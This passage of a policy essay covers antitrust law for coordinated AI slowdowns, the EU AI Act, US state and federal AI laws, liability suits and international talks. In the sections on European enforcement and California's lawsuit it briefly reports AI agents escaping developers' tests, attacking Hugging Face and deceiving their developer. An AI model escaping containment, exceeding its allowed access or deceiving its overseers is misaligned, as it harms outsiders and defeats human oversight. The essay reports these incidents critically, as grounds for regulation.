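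Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union bans agreements that restrict competition, including limits on production and technical development. An agreement can escape the ban under Article 101(3) if the companies prove four things:

1. It improves production or distribution, or promotes technical or economic progress.
2. Consumers get a fair share of the benefit.
3. Every restriction in it is indispensable to achieving the benefit.
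4. It does not let the companies eliminate competition for a substantial part of the products concerned.

A pause could plausibly meet the first two conditions, since the customers of AI companies would also suffer in a catastrophe. Indispensability is harder to prove, because a company would have to explain why a safeguard, a shorter delay or a decision by each company alone would not have worked. The fourth condition is a problem if every leading developer joins, though they could still compete on price and on the models they already sell.

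European law is nevertheless more receptive than American law to the argument that an agreement protects people. The Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors include a chapter on sustainability agreements and count upholding human rights as a sustainability goal. They offer a safe harbour for common standards that meet six conditions. Any competitor must be able to take part, nobody may be forced to, and members must remain free to exceed the standard. Members may exchange only the sensitive information that the standard requires, and outsiders must have fair access to the result. The standard must also not significantly raise prices or reduce quality, unless the members together hold no more than 20 percent of the market.

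A minimum standard for keeping sexual images of children out of image generators could fit these conditions well. The guidelines don't mention catastrophic AI risk. If a limit on development needed every developer to join, it would fail the condition that members may not force anyone to take part.

Companies with a new kind of question can ask the Commission for informal guidance. It may refuse, and its answer does not bind national courts. In July 2025 it used the procedure to reassure port operators who wanted to cooperate on buying electric equipment for moving containers. The Commission can also declare, on its own initiative and for reasons of public interest, that Article 101 does not apply to an agreement. Informal guidance would offer companies less than the waiver that Amodei wants from Washington.

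Shin-Shin Hua and Haydn Belfield assessed proposals for AI cooperation, mainly under European law, in a 2021 article for the *Yale Journal of Law and Technology*. They thought companies could lawfully carry out many of the proposals if they designed them carefully. OpenAI's promise to stop competing with a rival and help it was one of the harder cases. The article predates the 2023 guidelines, which improve the prospects for common standards but only slightly improve them for that promise.

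### How the carmakers' technical meetings became a cartel

A European decision from July 2021 shows when joint technical work between competitors becomes unlawful. BMW, Daimler and the Volkswagen group held regular meetings from 2009 to 2014 about removing nitrogen oxides from diesel exhaust. Their systems injected a fluid called AdBlue into the exhaust, and using more fluid could clean the exhaust better. The companies agreed on the size of the AdBlue tanks and how far a car should travel between refills, and exchanged estimates of how much fluid their cars would use.

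Each company therefore knew that the others would not compete by cleaning exhaust better than the law required, although all of them had the technology to do so. The Commission fined Volkswagen about €502 million and BMW about €373 million. Daimler avoided a fine of about €727 million because it had revealed the cartel. The case was the first in which the Commission treated an agreement about technical development alone as a cartel, since the companies had not fixed prices or divided up customers.

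The Commission objected to only some of what the carmakers did in the meetings. They could lawfully work together to standardise the opening through which drivers filled the tank, set quality standards for the fluid, and develop software for dosing it. This cooperation helped the systems work without determining how clean each car would be.

AI developers could draw a similar line. They can agree on how to measure whether a model helps someone build a weapon, but they shouldn't agree not to exceed the legal minimum or tell one another how much safety work they plan to skip. The 2021 decision shows that calling a meeting technical gives companies no protection. Like the 1969 American case against carmakers, it does not settle whether a pause is lawful.

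### The 2026 dispute over a waiver

Amodei's September essay asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that competitors could coordinate a slower pace of development. Altman thought the work could begin without one. According to *Sam Altman* (Constantin, 2026), he said OpenAI would slow down without waiting for Congress, and he distinguished pacing from stopping. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because OpenAI can delay its own training without anyone's permission but can't agree with Google that both will delay.

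*The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that both remarks soon appeared in the subscribers' lawsuit. Companies have a right to ask for a waiver, but the lawsuit may discourage executives from voicing their legal doubts.

Ferguson responded three days after the essay, saying that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for new regulations and an antitrust exemption at the same time (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). In his view, the regulations would protect established companies from newcomers, and the exemption would make matters worse. He was giving his personal opinion and did not name Anthropic.

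The combination deserves this suspicion because if a rule makes it expensive to enter a market, and the companies already in it may coordinate, neither new entrants nor competition among existing companies protects customers from high prices. The argument is weaker against a limit on only the most capable models, which would hold back the leaders first. It doesn't apply to an exemption for sharing jailbreaks, since anyone could join the sharing at little cost.

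The Trump administration later accused the companies of "moat-digging", or trying to keep competitors out. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that companies had approached both Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown. If so, they wanted more than the narrow waiver Amodei had publicly requested. But the administration's own position is awkward, because its Accord has the companies meet regularly to set standards, and the administration has given them no legal protection for what they agree there.

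Critics outside the government also distrust the request. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call it a ruse, though they accept that companies may need to hold safety talks and discuss how to structure them until Washington has better leadership. Europe's antitrust chief objects instead that competition itself reduces the risks of AI. This could be true of risks that customers can judge, but the race models and the record on safety testing give little reason to expect it for catastrophic risks.

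In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked its panel of antitrust experts whether companies that agree to slow down need special protection. Most opposed an exemption, and many of them wanted guidance from the agencies instead. Several recommended business review letters. One warned of a "long history" of industries using safety as a pretext for standards that harm competition. Another preferred guidance because it is easier to change than a statute. The Chamber chose the experts, did not name them and gave no count, so the survey is a better guide to their arguments than to how common each view is.

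Guidance, which the experts preferred, would settle most questions about testing, accident reports and technical standards, where the legal risk is already fairly low. It would not make an agreed slowdown legally safe. One of the experts noted that *Professional Engineers* arguably prevents agencies and courts from weighing safety against lost competition. Choosing guidance alone therefore means deciding that companies should not agree on the pace of AI development. One respondent almost said this directly, arguing that developers had shown they could not be trusted to keep AI safe and that the government should regulate them in advance.

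### Which safeguards an exemption would need

If Congress wants to let companies agree on a pause, it has several ways to make a cartel less likely. The bill and the Defense Production Act use different ones.

| Safeguard | Schiff–Banks bill | Defense Production Act |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow subject matter | Six kinds of security risk | Needs of national defence |
| Government observers | None | Officials take part in meetings |
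| Public minutes | None, and notices are secret | Officials keep a record but can withhold sensitive parts |
| No talk of prices or customers | Explicit limits only for information sharing | Depends on the plan that officials approve |
| End date | None | Five years, with renewal possible |

Limiting a safety agreement to a narrow subject helps most when an outsider can check that companies stay within it. A judge could do this if the agreement covered only models that fail a specified test for biological weapons, but "safety" is too broad a subject because almost any delay improves safety in some way. When companies share only tests and accident reports, it is easy to justify banning them from discussing prices, customers and launch dates. The ban can't be complete if they agree to a pause, because they have to tell one another when they will stop and start. They could instead give those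 dates to an independent evaluator, who would tell the others only whether each company was complying.

An observer from the antitrust division could interrupt if a conversation turned to prices. But officials can have interests of their own. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to drop its limits on surveillance and weapons, and a department that buys AI should not supervise meetings where its suppliers discuss what to restrict.

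Public minutes would help people who are not in the meetings, including customers, smaller developers and anyone whose rights an agreement affects. Publishing a new jailbreak before companies had fixed it would help attackers, so some details would have to be withheld until then. The bill allows much more secrecy than this requires. The department could publish the existence, length and general purpose of a pause without revealing the flaw that caused it.

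An end date makes companies show that they still need the exemption. From 1994, a temporary exemption let American universities agree on a common approach to financial aid, provided they admitted students without considering whether they could pay. Former students sued a group of leading universities in January 2022, alleging that some had favoured wealthy applicants and so had never qualified. Congress let the exemption lapse that September, and twelve of the universities later agreed to pay about $320 million in total, without admitting wrongdoing. The lawsuit could succeed only because the exemption had a clear condition and private plaintiffs could still go to court.

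## Rules that bind every competitor

An antitrust exemption would let companies agree on a limit, but any of them could still refuse. A law that sets the same limit for everyone applies without their agreement. A developer that obeys it isn't at a disadvantage to rivals that also obey it, and complying with a statute isn't a conspiracy under antitrust law. Karpf argues more generally that technology companies pursue profit and that regulation changes which uses of technology are profitable.

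Regulators still have to enforce the rule. In the two-firm game with D at 20, if the regulator catches every offender, the fine has to exceed 19.2 to make caution the better choice whatever the rival does. If the regulator catches only one offender in five, the fine has to exceed 96, nearly the whole prize. The rule also has to apply to every serious competitor, including those in other countries.

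### Human rights in European law

The EU's AI Act of 2024 applies to any company that sells AI in the EU, wherever it is based. The European Commission's *AI Act* lists nine banned practices, among them social scoring, scraping the internet to build face-recognition databases, and reading people's emotions at work or school. Eight of the bans have applied since February 2025. The ninth covers systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent, and took effect on December 2, 2026, eleven months after the Grok scandal. The maximum fine for breaking a ban is €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

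The Act regulates "high-risk" systems instead of banning them. These include software that sorts job applications, marks exams or decides who gets a loan. Their makers will have to manage risks, check the quality of their data, keep records and make sure a person can oversee the system. Most of these duties were to take effect in August 2026, but an amendment that summer, the *Digital Omnibus on AI*, postponed them to December 2, 2027. For AI built into regulated products, such as surgical robots, the date is now August 2, 2028.

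One reason for the delay was that the technical standards weren't ready. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, the standards bodies missed two deadlines in 2025 and had published only one of the standards by that October. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, complains that the amendment only postponed the rules and left excessive demands in place. A job applicant whom a biased system rejects would have the opposite complaint, since until late 2027 only older laws on discrimination and data protection will help. The delay applies to all competitors, but it penalises companies that had already spent money to meet the first date.

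The AI Act does not apply to systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, so it would not have settled a dispute like the one between Anthropic and the Pentagon, even in Europe.

Europe has also turned part of the UN Guiding Principles into law. A 2024 directive requires large companies to carry out human rights due diligence on their own operations and their suppliers. The EU narrowed it in early 2026, before it had applied to anyone. From July 2029 it will cover European companies with more than 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion in turnover, and foreign companies with that much turnover in the EU. The original thresholds for European companies were 1,000 employees and €450 million. The EU also dropped a common rule on victims' right to sue, leaving that to national law.

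The largest AI developers will probably still be covered. The bigger gap for them is that the directive requires them to check their suppliers but mostly not their customers. A developer would have to look into how a contractor in Kenya treats the people who label its data, but not whether a police force uses its model to track dissidents.

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, adopted a treaty on AI in 2024. Governments that join must keep public authorities' use of AI consistent with human rights. The treaty doesn't cover national defence, and it lets governments choose whether to apply its obligations to private companies or address the risks from their AI through "other appropriate measures". It therefore does little to give competing developers the same duties.

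### Sexual images and children's chatbots

Recent laws on specific harms are narrower but easier to enforce. The US Take It Down Act of 2025 made it a federal crime to publish intimate images of someone without their consent, including images made with AI. Since May 2026, platforms have had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. In Britain, it has been a crime since early 2026 to create such an image or ask someone else to create one.

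These laws mainly target users and platforms. A company whose tool makes the image may not be covered unless it also publishes the image, as X did with images from Grok. The new European ban is more useful against a race between developers because it applies to the tool.

California's law on companion chatbots, SB 243, took effect in January 2026. Operators must have a procedure for users who talk about suicide. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must also remind the user every three hours to take a break and that the chatbot is a machine, and it must take reasonable steps to keep the chatbot from producing sexual images for the user. People harmed by a violation can sue for at least $1,000. The law removes some of the advantage a company could gain by ignoring these risks, but because the duties towards minors depend on the company knowing a user's age, it also gives companies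 a reason not to find out how old their users are.

### Severe risks in Europe, California and New York

The AI Act's most important rules on catastrophic risk cover general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task. The law presumes that a model poses a "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10²⁵ operations. Its developer must then test it, reduce the dangers, secure it and report serious incidents. California and New York have much weaker laws with similar aims.

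| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Duties in August 2025, enforcement in August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| Threshold for the main duties | 10²⁵ operations | 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue | 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | Without undue delay | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
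| Maximum fine | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Power to take a model off the market | Yes | No | No |

Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand documents, conduct its own evaluations of models and restrict their sale. It could fine Anthropic up to about $2 billion, based on the company's annualised third-quarter revenue. Most leading developers have signed a code of practice that sets out how to comply with the law. Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, but the law still applies to both companies.

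The Commission may soon test these powers. Reuters reported on December 4, citing Bloomberg, that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as early as that month, after AI agents escaped from both companies' tests. However, the Act exempts research and testing done before a model goes on the market. The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks* (2026) reports that some lawyers think the exemption covers these tests. If they are right, the Act does not cover the stage at which the worst known incidents happened.

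SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, which makes their promises enforceable. The maximum fine equals about eight minutes of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue. Each company writes its own framework and can weaken it, as long as it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days. Developers must also disclose how they use outside evaluators. The law protects certain employees who report catastrophic dangers to the authorities or their managers, but not outside evaluators such as METR.

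The threshold of 10²⁶ operations is already a problem because, by Kaplan's account, some Claude models that advanced the frontier fell below it. If California counts operations the same way, a developer could release one of the most capable models in the world without the report the law requires for frontier models. The European threshold is ten times lower and would cover more of these models.

The New York legislature first passed a stronger bill, which would have banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. After lobbying by technology companies, Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated a version closer to California's law, with fines a tenth as large as those in the original bill. Illinois passed a similar transparency law in 2026. These laws help outsiders see what a developer is doing, but none sets a level of safety that every developer must reach.

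### Congress and the states

The United States has no comprehensive federal law on frontier AI, and the White House Accord is voluntary. Members of Congress had introduced dozens of AI bills by September (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). Much of the argument has been about pre-emption, the use of federal law to override state law.

In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. Republicans tried again that November (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*), and President Trump then signed an executive order against state AI laws. In June 2026 a Republican and a Democrat in the House published a draft that offered more in exchange for overriding state laws. It would override them for three years and write existing federal AI programmes into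 law (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

A single national rule helps when companies are racing, because every American developer faces the same requirement instead of fifty different ones. But if the national rule is weak and pre-empts state laws, it lowers the standard for everyone. Three years is also a long time to suspend the states' power to respond, given how quickly Claude has taken on Anthropic's own research.

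Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January 2027. Senate Democrats are preparing a comprehensive AI bill, but it would need Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to survive but thinks a federal standard has become possible.

### Amodei's five principles

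In June 2026 Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, argued that transparency laws were no longer enough and that government should be able to block a dangerous model's release, much as American regulators can ground an unsafe aircraft. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, this went far beyond anything under serious consideration in Washington. His November essay went further still, with five principles for a law that would apply only to companies at or near the frontier:

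1. Risk assessment: a developer assesses each frontier model when it starts training it or using it internally, not just before release, and discloses serious incidents.
2. Testing and auditing: a government agency or licensed private testers examine models for biological, cyber and national security dangers and for loss of control. The government can block a release or a training run.
3. Embedded evaluators: every frontier developer has to admit them.
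4. A speed limit: a developer waits 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve the next one.
5. Pacing: the government blocks models that cross set capability thresholds unless their safety and security have improved to match.

Parekh (2026) points out in *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* that the second and fifth principles together come close to a licence to train, and thinks they got too little attention. They would impose a far stronger obligation than SB 53 does, because a company couldn't satisfy them just by describing its risks. They would also give officials a lot of power. The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic shows how a government could abuse that power, and Amodei asks for a defined administrative process to prevent secretive or arbitrary decisions.

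The speed limit is the newest idea. If a developer would otherwise train three such models a year, a 60-day wait after each would keep its latest model out of capability research for about half the year. The slowdown would be smaller than that, because older models could continue the work. Anthropic's voluntary wait is only 14 days, though The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that it could get longer. The gap between 14 and 60 days is roughly what one would expect from the race models, since a company that waits loses time to its rivals only if they don't have to wait too.

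Amodei wants federal law to set minimum standards that states can exceed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees on frontier models but would accept federal pre-emption of state law on subjects such as deepfakes and child safety. That would be bad for people depicted in deepfakes, because states have often acted on such harms before Congress did.

On the same day, OpenAI's leaders published an essay that also called for shared limits on capability, but Parekh notes that it named no enforcer. In June, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) had found a related weakness in OpenAI's earlier proposal for federal law: it listed obligations without saying that they had to be carried out in order or what had to be in place first. Amodei's plan has the same problem to some extent, because a threshold is useless until an agency can test whether a model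 has crossed it.

### Making companies pay for harm

Liability law makes a company pay for the harm it causes to outsiders, rather than prescribing precautions. This suits dangers that a regulator has not foreseen, because it gives the company a reason to look for them itself.

Liability works only if victims can win in court. Suppose a $20 million safeguard would prevent $50 million of harm. If courts made the company pay for all of that harm, the safeguard would be worth buying. If only one victim in ten can prove what caused the harm, the company expects to pay $5 million and saves money by skipping the safeguard. A catastrophe could also do more damage than the company could pay for. Amodei and Mowshowitz both want regulation as well as liability, and Amodei adds that complying with a safety law should not protect a company from being sued.

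European law will become stricter for products that go on sale after December 9, 2026. A new directive treats software, including AI, as a product, and someone injured by a defective product won't have to prove that the maker was careless. The directive covers death, injury, damaged property and lost data, but not discrimination or breaches of privacy on their own.

California's suit against OpenAI is the most important current test in the United States. Attorney General Rob Bonta filed it on November 16, 2026, over the July attack on Hugging Face. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack was the predictable result of a culture that put growth and rapid development ahead of safety. It also alleges that OpenAI deliberately left safeguards off its experimental models, missed signs that agents had escaped, and learned of the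 attack only when Hugging Face told it. Its argument that outsiders should not have to "bear the cost of protecting themselves" from AI companies' unsafe experiments is a legal version of the economists' point about negative externalities.

Bonta is suing OpenAI under California's general laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. SB 53 might have been little help, because its definition of a critical safety incident covers losing control of a model only if someone dies or is injured, though a model that deceives its developer can count in some circumstances. OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times in testing but had publicly disclosed 27 cases, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

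The state is seeking a penalty of $2,500 for each violation by each of two defendants. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation, the total would be $400,000, about five minutes of OpenAI's revenue. A court could instead count each person misled as a violation, which would make the total much larger. The state also wants the court to make OpenAI give up any profits from the alleged violations and change how it works, which would matter more than the penalties.

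OpenAI says California's lawsuit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). That is a poor defence if OpenAI was careless, but a court order against one company does bind only that company, and its rivals will become more careful only if they expect to be sued too.

In October 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) confirmed that it had sent subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). The FTC later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands. Since September 2025 it has also been studying how seven companies, including Meta, OpenAI and Character.AI, protect children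 who use their chatbots.

The FTC is relying on its power over unfair or deceptive practices. The ban on deception makes companies keep their promises, so a developer faces less legal risk if it promises little about safety. Anthropic and OpenAI have already made their promises more conditional. The FTC also usually can't fine a company for a first offence of this kind.

### Sacks's objection and the limits of regulation

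David Sacks argues that a regulator would become "a DMV for AI", a reference to the state offices where Americans wait for driving licences (Kahn 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*). In his view, developers would have to wait for approval of their models, China would not accept the same constraints, and only companies like Anthropic could easily comply, so open models and start-ups would suffer. He also thinks AI is too powerful to centralise.

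Amodei replies that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow down frontier companies and help smaller ones, for example by exempting developers below a certain revenue. Kahn compares AI rules with food safety rules, which large chains find easier to follow than small restaurants do. He says San Francisco still has more than 3,000 restaurants, and the public is better off with the rules. He adds that China already has stricter laws than the United States on labelling AI-generated content.

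The exemptions address much of the complaint that compliance costs weigh more heavily on small companies. If compliance cost $10 million a year, that would be 10 percent of revenue for a company with $100 million in revenue, but about 0.015 percent for Anthropic. SB 53's main duties would not apply to the smaller company. An exemption doesn't help a well-funded challenger that trains a frontier model before it has many customers, but such a company can probably afford the tests.

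Queues are a more serious worry. Google released four models in seven weeks, and an agency that tested one model at a time and needed a month for each would have taken four months to test them. Licensed private testers could work in parallel, as Amodei suggests, but if developers chose and paid them, the testers might compete by being lenient. To prevent that, the government would have to assign the testers or inspect them closely.

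Companies also try to influence the rules that will bind them. Leading the Future, a political campaign group, started in 2025 with more than $100 million from backers including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. It soon announced that it would oppose the congressional campaign of Alex Bores, the New York legislator behind the RAISE Act. Anthropic gave $20 million to an opposing group. A company with a stake in a rule can still be right about it, but a legislator who hears mostly from developers will learn little about the people their products harm.

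Countries compete as well. In July 2025 more than 40 European companies, including the AI developer Mistral, asked the EU to delay the AI Act by two years to keep Europe competitive, and the 2026 amendment gave them part of what they wanted. A developer can't escape the Act by moving abroad, because the Act applies to sales in Europe. But it can withhold products from Europe, as Meta did with some of its models in 2024, blaming unpredictable regulation. A government that fears losing jobs or access to the latest models faces the same pressure to lower its standards as a company does.

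### Steps between countries

Only an agreement between governments can relieve that pressure. On November 30, 2026, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use (UK Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). The G20 is a better forum for this than the EU because both the United States and China belong to it. But Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a British AI law, so Britain may ask others to accept duties that its own companies don't yet have.

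The United States and China are setting up an incident hotline, which dates from a Chinese state visit in September. It could be most useful if one country's AI agents broke into the other's computers, because a quick explanation might stop the victim from treating an accident as an attack, but it would not make either country's companies more careful.

Talks on weapons have taken the longest. On November 21, 2026, after 13 years of discussion, governments at a UN conference in Geneva agreed to start developing rules for autonomous weapons, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). Experts have two years to write a text. If it became binding, an army refused by one supplier could no longer turn to another in a country that had joined. Governments have not decided whether it will be binding. The United States proposed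 working towards a non-binding agreement over five years, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.
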